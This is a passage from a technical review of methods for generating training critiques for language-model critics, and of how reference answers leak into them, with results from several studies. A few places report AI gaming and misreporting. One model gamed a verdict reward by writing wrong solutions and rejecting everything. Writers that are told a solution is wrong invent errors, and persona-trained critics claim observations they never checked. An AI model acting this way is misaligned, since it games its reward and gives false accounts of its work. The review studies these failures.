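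The references were not always right. The researchers had another model solve the problems and accepted its answer if a reward model scored the solution highly enough. This procedure was about 75% accurate on standard benchmarks and about 85% accurate on 100 problems that people checked by hand. When the accepted answer is wrong, the writer receives a wrong solution as its reference, and a correct candidate counts as flawed. A writer that relies on the reference then has to invent an error. The blind check in self-validation helps somewhat, because a correction that leads to a wrong answer may contain a visible error.

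### Full solutions with a simpler filter

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues showed Gemini 1.0 Pro full reference solutions and had it write critiques. They likened this to reference-guided grading, in which a model grades an answer with a correct one beside it. They kept the critiques that reached the right verdict and used them to train a smaller critic, Gemma2-9B. When this critic chose among several of Gemini's solutions to each grade-school problem, the share of problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%.

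Although the critic had trained only on grade-school mathematics, it also worked out an "Expected Answer" for a competition problem, as it had in the streaming-service example. The candidate solution simplified −1 + 3(*x* − 8)/2 to 3*x*/2 − 23/2. The critic expanded the expression and correctly got 3*x*/2 − 13, but it didn't do this reliably. Across 32 critiques, it gave the solution an average probability of 0.438 of being correct, which is close to undecided.

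*Critique to Verify* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes Mirror-Critique, a method that gives full solutions to a much smaller writer, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers tell the writer in the prompt not to mention the "ground truth" or the "correct answer", then keep the critiques whose verdicts are right.

The paper's printed example asks for the smallest number of games a 16-team tournament needs so that, among any three teams, at least two have played each other. The candidate's answer is 65. The critique approves the general approach, then gives the right calculation as 120 − 64 = 56 and ends with "The correct answer is 56", despite the instruction. There are 120 possible games, and 64 is the largest number that can go unplayed without leaving three teams that have never met. The critique explains what the 64 stands for but not how to find it, so a reader has to know the relevant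 theorem to confirm the correction.

Yang and colleagues also had people check the content of critiques that had passed the filter, using a sample of 30 from each of two datasets. These reviewers judged 80.0% of the critiques accurate in one dataset and 76.7% in the other. About a fifth of the critiques therefore reached the right verdict with faulty comments. Because the samples are small, the true share in the first dataset could be anywhere from about 10% to 37%.

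The trained critic weighted the votes of 16 solutions to each problem. The table compares the accuracy of this weighted vote with that of a simple majority vote, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

| How the final answer was chosen | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 55.7% | 61.8% |
| Critic after fine-tuning on critiques | 55.5% | 62.2% |
| Same critic after reinforcement learning | 58.2% | 63.0% |

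Fine-tuning on the critiques gave little or no improvement over counting votes. Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which the critic wrote its own critiques without the reference and was rewarded for correct verdicts. Fine-tuning was still useful preparation, because the original model almost never produced a usable critique and often repeated its instructions instead. Critiques written without the reference might have taught the format equally well, but the researchers did not test them.

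SCRIT gained much more from fine-tuning alone, but its stricter filter may not be the reason. Its writer and critic were also far larger, and its tests measured corrections instead of votes.

### A solution with the numbers hidden

If the writer is likely to copy numbers from the solution, a developer can hide the numbers and leave the method visible. Toshniwal, Moshkov and colleagues (2024) did this in *OpenMathInstruct-1* when generating solutions for training data. They wanted the open model Mixtral to write solutions that mixed text with Python code. Their benchmarks already included plain-text solutions, so in principle Mixtral only had to translate these into code.

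When Mixtral saw the full text, it produced right answers for many more problems, but many of its programs simply printed the final answer. The researchers struggled to filter these out because the model copied the answer in so many different ways. Checking the final answer didn't help, since a copied answer is always right.

They then replaced every calculated number with a letter and kept the numbers given in the question, so Mixtral could see which calculations to do but not their results. In one problem, Lynne buys 7 books about cats and 2 about the solar system for $7 each, along with 3 magazines for $4 each. The masked solution gives the number of books as 7 + 2 = M, their cost as M × 7 = N, the cost of the magazines as 3 × 4 = P and the total as N + P = Q.

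The table shows coverage, the share of problems for which Mixtral produced at least one solution with the right answer. MATH is a set of competition problems.

| What Mixtral saw | MATH, 224 attempts per problem | GSM8K, 128 attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 80.1% | 99.1% |
| Problem and masked solution | 85.9% | 99.9% |
| Problem and masked solution, with examples from the same subject | 87.5% | not tested |

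With examples from the same subject but no masked solutions, coverage on MATH was 80.1%. The extra solutions also seem to have been good training material. Toshniwal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on solutions written with masked references, and separately on an equal number written without references. The first version scored 77.7% on 1,000 held-out GSM8K problems and the second scored 73.8%. On MATH the scores were 37.4% and 36.9%, a difference of only five problems.

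Masking would probably help a critique writer too. If a letter replaces the answer, the writer can't reject a solution just because its last line differs from the reference. In the shop problem, it would have to calculate A and B before it could object to the 80.

The masked solution still reveals the method, including any unusual substitution that a critic would be unlikely to find. A writer may also reject a valid solution that uses a different method. Masking helps little with proofs or multiple-choice questions, where the important information isn't a number.

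### Only the verdict

Some developers give the writer only the verdict. *Double-Checker* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to criticise and revise its own answers. A large model first attempts each problem, and a program compares its answer with the key. The writer then receives one of two prompts, depending on whether the answer is right or wrong. Each critique must contain an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a verdict.

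A writer shown only a yes-or-no verdict on the solution gets at most one bit of information. It is very unlikely to leak the reference answer explicitly, because it can name that answer only by working it out or guessing. But the verdict in its critique still comes straight from the prompt. If the writer is told that a solution is wrong but can't find the error, it has a strong incentive to make one up.

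If the original answer was right, the researchers keep the critique without testing it. If it was wrong, a model uses the critique to revise the solution, and the researchers discard the example unless the new answer is right. This is a weak test, because the reviser is a strong model that might have solved the problem on a second attempt anyway.

The trained models performed well. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks, four in mathematics and one in science.

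| Training | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary solutions to the same questions | 53.9% | 71.6% |
| Solutions and critiques | 61.9% | 75.4% |

The training set had only 1,730 examples. In the test, the model had to decide without a verdict whether to revise its answer. The smaller model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 57.3% to 62.7% after it criticised its own answers once, so it had learned something useful.

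The average overstates the gain in mathematics. Half of the smaller model's 8-point advantage over the model trained on ordinary solutions comes from GPQA, a set of four-option science questions. The model trained on ordinary solutions scored 24.2% on GPQA, about what guessing would give. Xu and colleagues call the verdict "indispensable" for good critiques, but their ablations test the mix of training data and do not remove the verdict from the writer's prompt.

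Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a more direct comparison in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. They built DeepSeek-GRM, a model that compares answers to a question by writing criteria, critiquing the answers against them, and then scoring each answer. To collect training critiques, they first sampled outputs without showing the model which answer was best, and kept those that scored the best answer highest. They left out questions on which every attempt succeeded, because those were too easy.

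For some questions, the writer almost never ranked the answers correctly within the permitted number of attempts. The researchers therefore added "hinted sampling", in which the prompt also told the writer which answer was best. The writer got one attempt per question, and the researchers kept the output if its scores agreed with the hint. They noticed that these outputs sometimes "shortcut the generated critique", especially on reasoning tasks. The writer already knew which answer was best and did less of the analysis needed to reach that conclusion.

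The overall scores below come from several benchmarks in which a model has to judge other models' answers.

| Critiques used in fine-tuning | Overall score |
|---|---|
| None (general instruction data only) | 66.1 |
| Hinted only | 67.4 |
| Blind only | 68.0 |
| Hinted and blind | 68.8 |

Despite the shortcuts, the hinted critiques improved the model, both alone and combined with the blind ones. The blind critiques helped slightly more, by 0.6 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that shortcuts may be the reason. But the writer had more than one blind attempt at each question and only one with a hint, so the two sets probably also differed in size and in the questions they covered. The gap is also small for a comparison that doesn't isolate the effect of the hint.

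Training on these critiques mattered less after later reinforcement learning, which raised the score of the model trained on both kinds from 68.8 to 69.9 and the score of the model trained on neither from 66.1 to 68.7.

In the same work, a verdict influenced a model that never received it. Four times for each question, GPT-4o wrote criteria for judging the answers and then scored the answers. The researchers kept the criteria that had led to the right scores and gave them to other models. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, Gemma-2-27B's accuracy was 59.1% without criteria, 64.0% with its own and 68.0% with the selected ones.

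Some of that gain may reflect GPT-4o's greater skill, but GPT-4o also improved, from 75.9% with unselected criteria to 77.8% with selected ones. If one answer is short and accurate and the other is long and careless, criteria that stress brevity will favour the right answer, and the selection will tend to keep them for that question. A critique based on those criteria depends on someone having known the verdict, even though no trace of the verdict appears in its text.

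### A little more after each failure

The writer may not need the same amount of help with every problem. *Context-CoT* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with no help and adds a little whenever an attempt fails. The method produces training data for models that answer questions about long documents, so it collects worked answers rather than critiques. The documents describe invented rules, products and procedures that no model could know in advance.

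Another model writes a reference answer for each question and a list of about seven yes-or-no criteria. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. A teacher model sees only the document and the question, and writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. A judge model compares them with the reference answer and all the criteria, which the teacher can't see.
3. If the attempt meets every criterion, the researchers keep it.
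4. If not, the teacher sees one criterion that it failed and tries again. It gets at most five such retries.

The researchers collected attempts from six teachers. About 85% of the attempts passed, and for each question they selected the passing attempt that best suited the model they wanted to train. They compared the result with a baseline in which the teacher saw the reference answer from the start. The table gives the share of 1,899 test tasks on which the trained model met every criterion.

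| Training data | Qwen3.5-4B | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.06% | 3.04% |
| Reference answers without reasoning | 9.32% | 4.25% |
| Reasoning by a teacher that saw the answer | 8.59% | 2.71% |
| Context-CoT | 12.85% | 7.57% |

Training on reasoning written with the answer in view didn't help either model. Both did slightly worse than without training, by about nine and six tasks, but these differences could easily be chance. Context-CoT clearly improved both models.

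The comparison doesn't show how much of those gains came from hiding the answer. The baseline's teacher also saw all the criteria, and it was a single model, DeepSeek-R1, whereas Context-CoT drew on six other models. Only Context-CoT matched its examples to the student. In a closer test, Jin and colleagues removed only the step that judges attempts and reveals failed criteria. The score for Qwen3.5-4B fell from 12.85% to 11.07%, still well above the baseline. But that step also removes wrong answers, so even the 1.78-point fall is not due to leakage alone.

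The procedure also reveals more than the label "minimum-leakage" suggests. A teacher that fails five times has seen five of about seven criteria. Under the instructions for writing them, the criteria should cover the correct final outcome and refer to exact values from the document, so if the teacher gets the outcome wrong, the next criterion it sees may contain the answer.

A developer could adapt the idea to critiques by giving the writer hints in stages. The writer would first work without any hints. If its verdict was wrong, the developer would give it the correct verdict, and if its correction still failed, the developer would show it which step contained the error. The developer would reveal the final answer last, if at all. In the shop problem, most writers would never need a hint. The developer could also record how much help each critique required, then test whether critics learn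 less from critiques that required more.

### Blind critiques with the right verdict

Blind generation is the other extreme. The writer produces one or more critiques of each candidate without seeing the reference answer, and the developer then uses the answer key to discard critiques with the wrong verdict. Stronger filters can check more than the verdict. The main difficulty, already present in this basic version, is that blind generation works best where the writer needs the least help.

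Suppose a writer finds the real error in 80% of easy flawed solutions but only 5% of hard ones. When it misses the error, it approves the solution 90% of the time and rejects it for a mistaken reason the other 10%. A second writer finds errors at the same rates, but when it misses one, it is equally likely to approve or reject the solution. The table shows what would remain from 1,000 critiques of each kind.

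| Writer and solutions | Critiques kept | Share of these that find the real error |
|---|---|---|
| Usually approves when unsure, easy | 820 | 98% |
| Usually approves when unsure, hard | 145 | 34% |
| Guesses when unsure, easy | 900 | 89% |
| Guesses when unsure, hard | 525 | 10% |

The writer that usually approves solutions produces few critiques of hard ones. The writer that guesses produces more, but nearly all of the extra critiques are right only by luck. Sampling more critiques per solution doesn't help, because it increases the number of sound critiques and lucky ones by the same factor.

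Lucky rejections affect the critic in much the same way as leakage, though they aren't leakage in the strict sense because the writer reached its verdict without the reference. The critic still learns from critiques whose verdicts are always right but whose comments often give no valid reason for them.

The filter is even weaker for correct candidates. A writer that approves nearly everything will pass the filter on nearly all of them, even if it checks none of the steps. Without an adjustment, the training data will then contain many more approvals than rejections. A developer can restore the balance by discarding some approvals, but that doesn't make the remaining ones more thorough.

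Mixtral made 224 attempts at each MATH problem without seeing the reference answer, and still found no correct answer for about a fifth of the problems. The share of problems it solved at least once grew only with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so each further gain took many more attempts than the last. Its correct solutions were also unevenly distributed, with many for easy problems and few for hard ones.

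Toshniwal and colleagues partly corrected this by taking solutions from each problem in turn instead of at random from the whole collection. With the same amount of training data, this raised the trained model's score from 35.0% to 37.0% on MATH and from 74.3% to 75.3% on GSM8K. The method gives rare solutions more weight, but it can't supply any for problems that the writer never solved.

In SCRIT, blind critiques were clearly worse than reference-guided ones, while in DeepSeek-GRM they were slightly better than hinted ones. SCRIT's writer had to locate and correct errors in mathematics, and the reference it received was a whole solution, which could help it find them. DeepSeek-GRM's writer received only the name of the best answer, which told it what to conclude but not why. Writing blind was also easier in DeepSeek-GRM, because many of the questions called for choosing between answers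 rather than finding one faulty step.

The best result for DeepSeek-GRM before reinforcement learning came from using both critiques written with the reference answer and critiques written without it. This suggests showing the writer the reference only on examples where it fails without help. Leakage would then be concentrated in the hardest training examples, where it is also most difficult to detect.

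## Do instructions and rewriting keep the answer out of the text?

A developer can show the writer the whole reference, instead of hiding part of it, and control only what appears in the critique. The writer then keeps the accuracy it gains from seeing a full solution. The simplest method is to instruct the writer not to mention the reference. A developer can also present the reference as the writer's own knowledge, or have a model rewrite the finished critique. These methods work better against explicit leakage than against hidden dependence, because a verdict can come from the reference even if the critique never mentions it.

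### Forbidding the mention

Published prompts word the instruction in different ways:

- *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* gives the writer a hint based on test results and asks it to reason carefully about the hint. The prompt then adds: "Do NOT mention 'the hint' in your feedback."
- In Double-Checker, where the writer knows only whether a solution is right, Xu and colleagues tell it not to write anything like "you have already know your last solution is incorrect".
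- Ghiasvand Mohammadkhani (2024), in *Gap-Filling Prompting Enhances Code-Assisted Mathematical Reasoning*, has GPT-4 turn worked solutions into hints for small models. GPT-4 must then work the hints into the question "without introducing any additional numbers or directly mentioning any part of the answer".

*Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) uses a similar phrase for a different purpose. It asks for a critique "without directly providing the full answer", but the prompt contains only the problem and the student's solution, so there is no reference answer to conceal. The instruction only limits how much of the work the critique does for the student.

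In the shop problem, a writer that is not allowed to mention the reference can change "According to the reference solution, the final price is 75" to "The final price is 75, not 80". This removes the citation, but the critique still gives the answer without deriving it.

A ban on stating the answer itself goes further, but it also removes the arithmetic from a sound critique. What remains might be "Step 3 is wrong. Check which price the second 25% applies to." That is useful feedback for a student but less useful as training data, because the critic has to learn to reject step 3 without first writing the calculation that shows why. The prompts for Double-Checker and for the code critiques forbid both "direct solutions" and any mention of the hint or verdict.

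Models don't always follow instructions to keep the answer out of their critiques, as the Mirror-Critique example showed. The code pipeline also has to filter out critiques that mention the hint, which suggests that the instruction alone was not enough.

A perfect filter for the word "hint" would still leave much of the hint's influence in place. If a program passes some of its tests, the hint contains an input, the expected output and the actual output, and a critique can include the expected output without revealing its source. The hint recommends "concise and positive feedback" if the program passes every test, and telling the user to start again if it fails every test. The test results therefore influence the length and tone of a critique as well as its verdict, and a critic trained on such data may learn to approve programs without much checking.

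Double-Checker fixes the verdict even more firmly, because the template that the writer fills in already contains the word "Correct" or "Incorrect" under "Overall judgment". The analysis comes before the verdict in the text but cannot change it. For correct solutions, Xu and colleagues then add a standard line to the training example: "From my last analysis, I have already got the right answer." This trains the model to attribute the verdict to its analysis, although the verdict came from the answer key.

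### Telling the writer to derive the answer first

An instruction can also control when the writer uses the answer. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this on models that solve problems. One comparison always showed the writer the answer, changed only its instructions, and measured the share of reasoning texts that stated the correct final answer within their first fifth.

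| How the training texts were produced | Texts that state the answer early |
|---|---|
| Without the answer | 26.6% |
| With the answer and an instruction to derive it first | 36.0% |
| With the answer and no such instruction | 47.4% |

Students trained on texts from a writer that had seen the answer were less accurate than students trained on texts from a writer that had not. Instructing the writer to derive the answer first recovered about two-thirds of that loss, leaving a gap of less than one point. This is good evidence that an instruction can improve the texts' value as training data as well as their wording.

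Students trained on ordinary answer-visible texts also learned to answer early. On a set of competition problems, they stated the right answer early in 45% to 49% of their solutions, compared with about 36% for students trained on blind texts. The answer-visible group's solutions were longer and less accurate, even though its training texts were shorter. The paper's explanation is that these students never learned to derive an unknown answer.

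A writer following this instruction in the shop problem would start with the calculation: "The cut leaves 60. The rise adds 25% of 60, which is 15, so the price is 75. Step 3 is therefore wrong." The benefit for critics is still inferred from results with solvers.

### Presenting the reference as the writer's own knowledge

*IdeaAnchor* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares different methods of stopping a model from revealing what it has seen, and measures how often it still does. The model writes research proposals rather than critiques. It reads the titles and abstracts of five to seven papers and proposes a new project that builds on them. While producing training data, it also sees an "anchor" that another model extracted from a real paper that built on the same work. The anchor includes about seven criteria for a good proposal, such as identifying a particular gap in the earlier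 research.

The researchers compared six strategies with a naive baseline. The last column below adapts each one to the shop problem for illustration.

| Strategy | What the writer receives | A version for the shop problem |
|---|---|---|
| Naive baseline | The anchor, with no rule against mentioning it | "Criterion: the critique notes that the second 25% applies to 60." |
| Persona knowledge | The criteria as observations it has already made | "You have noticed that the second 25% applies to a smaller price." |
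| Bottleneck PI (privileged information) | Single keywords | "Base" |
| Quality characteristics | Qualities that the text should have | "A good critique checks what each percentage is taken of." |
| Critique-edit | Nothing for the first draft, then the anchor for revising it | The draft approves 80, and the writer then corrects it |
| Uncertainty steering | The anchor, to use in stages of exploring, reflecting and refining | "Might the two changes apply to different prices?" |
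| Weighted SFT (supervised fine-tuning) | Only the weight of each kind of criterion | "Arithmetic: high. Presentation: low." |

Persona knowledge needs little more than text editing. A program removes openings such as "The proposal should" from each criterion. It joins the criteria about motivation with "Furthermore" and puts them after a sentence telling the model that "you have observed several important trends and gaps". The criteria about method come next, as features of a research direction that the model is told it believes is promising. The prompt never uses words such as "criteria" or "rubric", so the model has no document to cite.

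Qwen3-8B wrote 50 proposals under each strategy, five for each of ten problems. Chen and colleagues counted a proposal as leaking if it referred to or quoted the anchor. They searched for phrases such as "the rubric says" and read every proposal. A judge model scored each proposal by the fraction of criteria it met. ROUGE-L measures how many words a proposal shares, in the same order, with the proposal based on the real paper.

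| Strategy | Leakage | Criteria met | ROUGE-L | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive baseline | 100% (50 of 50) | 0.836 | 0.147 | 5 |
| Persona knowledge | 0% (0 of 50) | 1.000 | 0.193 | 2 |
| Bottleneck PI | 0% (0 of 50) | 0.522 | 0.164 | 7 |
| Quality characteristics | 4% (2 of 50) | 1.000 | 0.192 | 1 |
| Critique-edit | 4% (2 of 50) | 1.000 | 0.193 | 3 |
| Uncertainty steering | 4% (2 of 50) | 0.955 | 0.186 | 4 |
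| Weighted SFT | 2% (1 of 50) | 0.701 | 0.156 | 6 |

Critique-edit and uncertainty steering had two cases each, all false positives in which the model used "criterion" in its ordinary academic sense. Without these, quality characteristics has the highest leakage of the six strategies. Chen and colleagues still rank it first overall, but they chose persona knowledge for their own training data.

The drop in leakage from 100% to almost zero is far too large to be chance. The six strategies differ by only one or two proposals, which is too few to mean much. If the true leakage rate were 6%, a sample of 50 independent texts would still contain no leaks about one time in twenty, and these texts are not fully independent because they cover only ten problems.

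The naive baseline also had no instructions about the structure of the output, which may be why it met fewer criteria than persona knowledge even though the model was given the same anchor. A baseline with those instructions and a plain "do not mention the criteria" would have shown whether the more elaborate strategies are necessary.

In the table, more overlap with the real paper's proposal also counts as better. That makes sense for judging whether a proposal resembles a successful one, but it is ambiguous as a measure of leakage, because a model that silently copied the anchor's ideas would also score well. The leakage column includes only visible references and quotations, so a score of 0% doesn't mean that the model could have written the proposals without the anchor.

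Persona knowledge poses a particular risk for critiques because the writer may claim to have noticed something it was told, as in "I notice that the second percentage applies to a smaller price." A critic that learns this style will report its own observations in the same confident tone, whether or not it has checked them.

### Removing comparisons afterwards

An older method lets the model discuss the reference and rewrites the critique afterward. Ke, Wen and colleagues (2023) used it in *CritiqueLLM* to train a model that grades answers to a wide range of user requests. They wanted critiques that didn't need a reference but were as specific as those written with one. On the AlignBench benchmark, GPT-4's scores for individual answers correlated with human scores at 0.629 when it saw a reference and 0.523 when it didn't.

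Their method has two main steps, after GPT-4 has answered each request and people have checked and corrected its answer to serve as the reference:

1. GPT-4 compares another model's answer with the reference, then writes a score and an explanation.
2. GPT-4 removes direct comparisons with the reference from the critique but keeps the informative details. It also checks that the score and the explanation still agree, and changes them if they don't.

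How well this works depends on what the first critique contains. In the shop problem, the writer might produce: "The reference gives 75, because 25% of 60 is only 15. The candidate gives 80, so it is wrong." Rewriting can turn this into a sound critique by keeping the calculation and removing the first three words. But if the original says only that "80 differs from the reference answer of 75", removing the comparison leaves "80 is wrong". The only reason for the verdict has gone, and the verdict remains. (Some test designers use a cruder version of this step and simply mask the answer in feedback.)

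On open-ended requests, a rewritten critique can also depend on which reference the writer saw. Suppose a user asks for advice on sleeping better and the reference recommends less caffeine. The first critique says "Unlike the reference, the answer doesn't mention caffeine", and the rewritten one says "The answer doesn't mention caffeine". The rewritten version reads like an independent judgement about what good advice must include. With a different but equally good reference, the complaint might have been about screens or exercise. The critic can't predict which omission the writer will criticize, so it learns to complain about one more or less at random.

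Ke and colleagues also produced critiques that compare two answers, using two methods. In the first, GPT-4 compared the answers with the reference in view, then removed mentions of the reference from the comparison. In the second, it first removed mentions of the reference from the critique of each answer, then compared the answers without seeing it. They discarded the 7.7% of pairs for which the two methods gave different winners.

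This check catches inconsistent verdicts but shows little about whether the critiques depend on the reference. Both routes start from the same scored critiques, which GPT-4 wrote while seeing the reference. On the second route, GPT-4 can usually find the winner by comparing the two scores. An error in those first critiques that carries through both routes will therefore pass the check. The check also applies only to comparisons of two answers, not to the rewritten critiques of single answers.

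CritiqueLLM outperformed ChatGPT and the open models that Ke and colleagues tested. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rewriting step, because CritiqueLLM also differed in its training tasks, references and data filtering.

Information theory puts one limit on what rewriting can do. Let *c*′ be the rewritten critique. If the rewriter sees the problem, the candidate and the original critique but not the reference, then

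*I*(*C*′; *R* | *X*, *Y*) ≤ *I*(*C*; *R* | *X*, *Y*)

so the rewritten critique can't reveal more about the reference than the original did. In CritiqueLLM, however, the rewriter sees the reference too, and the inequality no longer applies. GPT-4 could add further details from the reference while it removes the comparisons. A rewriter without the reference would be safer. A developer could also ask it to delete any objection that it can't confirm from the problem and the candidate, although a weak rewriter would then delete some sound objections as well.

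Critique-edit, from the IdeaAnchor comparison, reverses CritiqueLLM's order. The model first writes a critique without the reference, then revises it with the reference in view. If the draft already identified the real error, the revision may change little, and much of the final text will be reasoning that the model could produce without the reference. On a hard problem, the model may have to replace the whole draft.

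### Having the critic write its own reference

MultiCritique (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*) keeps the reference in the training text. GPT-4 first writes a task description, a list of criteria and a reference response that meets them. Four models then use all three to critique a candidate response one sentence at a time, and GPT-4 merges their best comments. The four models' prompt doesn't forbid them to mention the reference.

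In MultiCritique, the critic is given only the request and the candidate, and learns to write the task description, the criteria and a reference response before the critique. In the shop problem, it would first work out that the price falls to 60 and rises to 75, then compare the candidate's 80 with its own result. A mention of "the reference" in the critique is harmless here, because the critic has already written one. SCRIT instead left its analysis of the reference out of the training text.

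Giving the critic the reference also makes sense because the final scores depend on it. GPT-4's instructions place the reference at about 8 out of 10 and require a lower score for any worse response. Without a reference, a critic would have to imitate scores based on a comparison it can't make.

The method's weakness is that the critic's own reference may be wrong. If the critic also treats the two changes as cancelling out, it will write 80 as its reference and approve the candidate. The method also makes the critic's output longer and more expensive.

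When Lan and colleagues removed the reference from the training text, GPT-4's rating of the critiques fell from 5.71 to 5.21 out of 10. The share of successful revisions in mathematics and coding fell from 19.33% to 16.42%. The correlation between the critic's scores and human scores hardly changed, from 58.15 to 57.72 on a scale of 100.

The last result is difficult to interpret. Lan and colleagues left the reference empty for mathematics and coding because references made the critiques of those problems less diverse, so the fall can't come from losing mathematical references during training. It might reflect a general benefit of writing a good response first, or just variation between training runs.

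Each request came with three candidates, so two passes through the data would train the critic on the same description, criteria and reference six times. Training on them only once raised the correlation with human scores from 57.47 to 63.85. Lan and colleagues suspected that the repetition made the critic overfit to this material at the expense of the critiques.

### Does the dependence remain?

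The main objection to bans, personas and rewriting is that they remove mentions of the reference answer but not the critique's dependence on it. The critique that approves every step of the shop solution and then rejects the result contains no forbidden phrase or comparison, so a rewriter could leave it unchanged. Deleting phrases such as "According to the reference solution" stops the critic from citing a document it doesn't have, but the critic still has to guess the same values and verdicts.

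The IdeaAnchor results suggest that texts with no visible leakage can still depend heavily on the anchor. With persona knowledge, Qwen3-8B's proposals met every criterion. Without the anchor, the same model met 10.9% of the criteria on a separate benchmark, and training on the persona texts raised this to 16.3%. The figures are not directly comparable, because the benchmark used other papers, criteria edited by experts and a strict judge. But the gap is so wide that much of the persona texts' success probably came from the anchor and did not carry over to the student. Researchers could test critiques more directly by scoring them before and after rewriting with a measure such as LAS, which is based on what a text reveals rather than what it mentions.

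Despite this objection, the remaining detail can still teach a critic where to look. The reference may be the only reason a writer notices that the second 25% applies to 60, but the critic can learn from this without the reference because the problem and the candidate contain everything needed to check it. After many similar critiques, the critic may learn to ask what each percentage is taken of. This argument is much weaker for an unusual substitution that nothing in the problem suggests, and it fails for "80 is wrong", which contains no detail to learn from.

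Ghiasvand Mohammadkhani's hints offer some support. GPT-4 wrote them while seeing the solution, but was instructed to include no calculations. A model with 250 million parameters then learned to write such hints from the question alone, and a second small model used them to write a program that computes the answer. The pair solved 24.86% of a set of grade-school problems. An earlier method without hints solved 15.7% with a program-writing model of the same size and 21.7% with one of 770 million parameters, more than the pair combined. The small model had therefore learned to produce useful guidance without seeing the solution. The two methods also used different training data, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the hints.

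IdeaAnchor provides a second piece of evidence, because models trained only on natural-science papers also improved at proposing machine-learning research. Memorising the anchors can't explain this, since the test covered another field. The models may have learned a general habit of looking for gaps between papers, although practice with the format could explain part of the gain. Chen and colleagues did not report a control in which the model trained on its own proposals written without the anchor.

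Two other versions of their training did better than the one with persona texts. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote the proposals, with the criteria openly in its prompt, the trained model met 21.7% of the benchmark's criteria, though the improvement may be because GPT-5.4-mini is a stronger writer. When the model wrote its own proposals and only the judge that rewarded it saw the criteria, it met 24.6%.

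## Can selection and reward favour critiques that do not depend on the answer?

A developer can also let the model write critiques without restriction, then keep or reward only the good ones. This requires a test that rejects critiques that depend on the reference answer. The two usual tests check whether the critique's verdict is right and whether the critique leads to a successful correction, but a critique that reveals the answer passes both.

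### Verdicts and corrections as tests

In the shop problem, a model that revises the solution after reading "The final price is 75, not 80" only has to copy the 75. As with Double-Checker's filter, a capable reviser may also succeed on its second attempt whatever the critique contains.

Whether a critique's verdict is correct is a noisy test of the critique's quality, even when the writer has not seen the reference answer. In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to solve mathematics problems and to critique its own solutions. The model writes a set of critiques of the same solution, called a second-order rollout, without seeing the reference answer. A program then gives 0.7 points for each correct verdict. Lucky guesses often earn this reward, unlike a reward for solving problems.

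To reduce this noise, Yang and colleagues have the model revise its solution using the critique. If the revision is correct, the critique receives a further 0.7 points if it rejected the original solution, or 0.1 if it approved it. This bonus improved both problem solving and verdicts on a set of 500 competition problems.

However, the bonus doesn't depend on whether the verdict was right. A critique that wrongly rejects a correct solution still gets 0.7 if the reviser keeps the right answer, while one that rightly approves it gets at most 0.8.

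Models can also exploit rewards for verdicts. When Yang and colleagues trained only a model's critiques, using solutions the model kept generating, the model appeared to learn to write wrong solutions and then call every solution wrong. Training the critiques on a fixed set of solutions worked better.

A critique writer that sees the reference answer can earn a reward for correct verdicts every time by comparing final answers. A reward for successful corrections would be worse, because the surest way to earn it is to put the answer in the critique. Training on text written with the answer in view can also harm a model in ways an answer check doesn't reveal. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, a model trained on such reasoning failed to finish 7.4% of its test problems, compared with 0.4% for a model trained on reasoning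 written without the answer.

### Checking that the critique is useful

On-Policy Critique Distillation adds a second check. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, have a weak model criticise a stronger model's answers without seeing the reference. The stronger model then revises each answer, and the researchers keep the critique only if it passes both checks:

keep = (the revised answer is correct) × (the critique is relevant and useful as guidance)

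Each factor is a check scored 0 or 1. The second is included because a correct revision may follow a critique that is vague, irrelevant or not responsible for the improvement. The first check doesn't require the original answer to be wrong. If the stronger model was already right and keeps its answer, any critique passes it, so only the second check can remove an empty one.

The stronger model then learns by self-distillation, with the critique in the teacher's prompt instead of a reference solution. On an instruction-following test, its average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 held-out science questions, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7% at the best of ten checkpoints but was 39.3% at the last.

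Jin and colleagues did not train with either check alone, so it is unknown how much each contributes. The closest evidence is an experiment without training, in which they chose one critique per question and used it to revise all 16 of the model's attempts. The table shows the share of science questions with at least one right answer among the 16.

| Critique used for revision | Questions solved |
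|---|---|
| None | 83.8% |
| A separate critique for each attempt | 90.4% |
| One that had turned a wrong answer right | 92.4% |
| One chosen at random | 87.4% |
| One that had turned a right answer wrong | 83.3% |

Misleading critiques clearly remove the benefit. But the two-point lead of the "best" critiques over separate ones is not evidence for selecting critiques by their results, because any question where a critique turned a wrong answer right already counted as solved in the second row. The extra questions must be ones for which no such critique existed.

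These checks would not stop a critique writer that sees the reference answer from leaking it. A critique such as "The final price is 75, not 80" would lead to a correct revision, and a judge might well call it relevant and useful.

A developer could add a rule against giving the answer away, like the one that *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) describes for training a tutor model by reinforcement learning. A judge model sees the correct answer and rejects a tutoring session if the tutor does any of the following:

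- states the final answer before the student does
- names the key method before the student has tried anything
- lays out the whole solution, leaving only arithmetic

If the tutor asks "What do you get when you factor out x?", that still counts as stating the step. The judge must quote the offending turn, and a majority of three votes decides.

Like the strict definition of leakage in *In-Place Feedback*, this rule suits tutoring better than screening a critic's training data. It would reject sound critiques that derive the answer, and it would miss critiques that depend on the reference answer without showing it.

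### Hints for problems a model cannot solve

Research on hints has gone further, because a hint is useful in training only if the model later manages without it. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, trains a model by comparing several attempts at the same problem. If all the attempts fail, the model learns nothing from them. A hint can help some attempts succeed, but those successes may depend on the hint.

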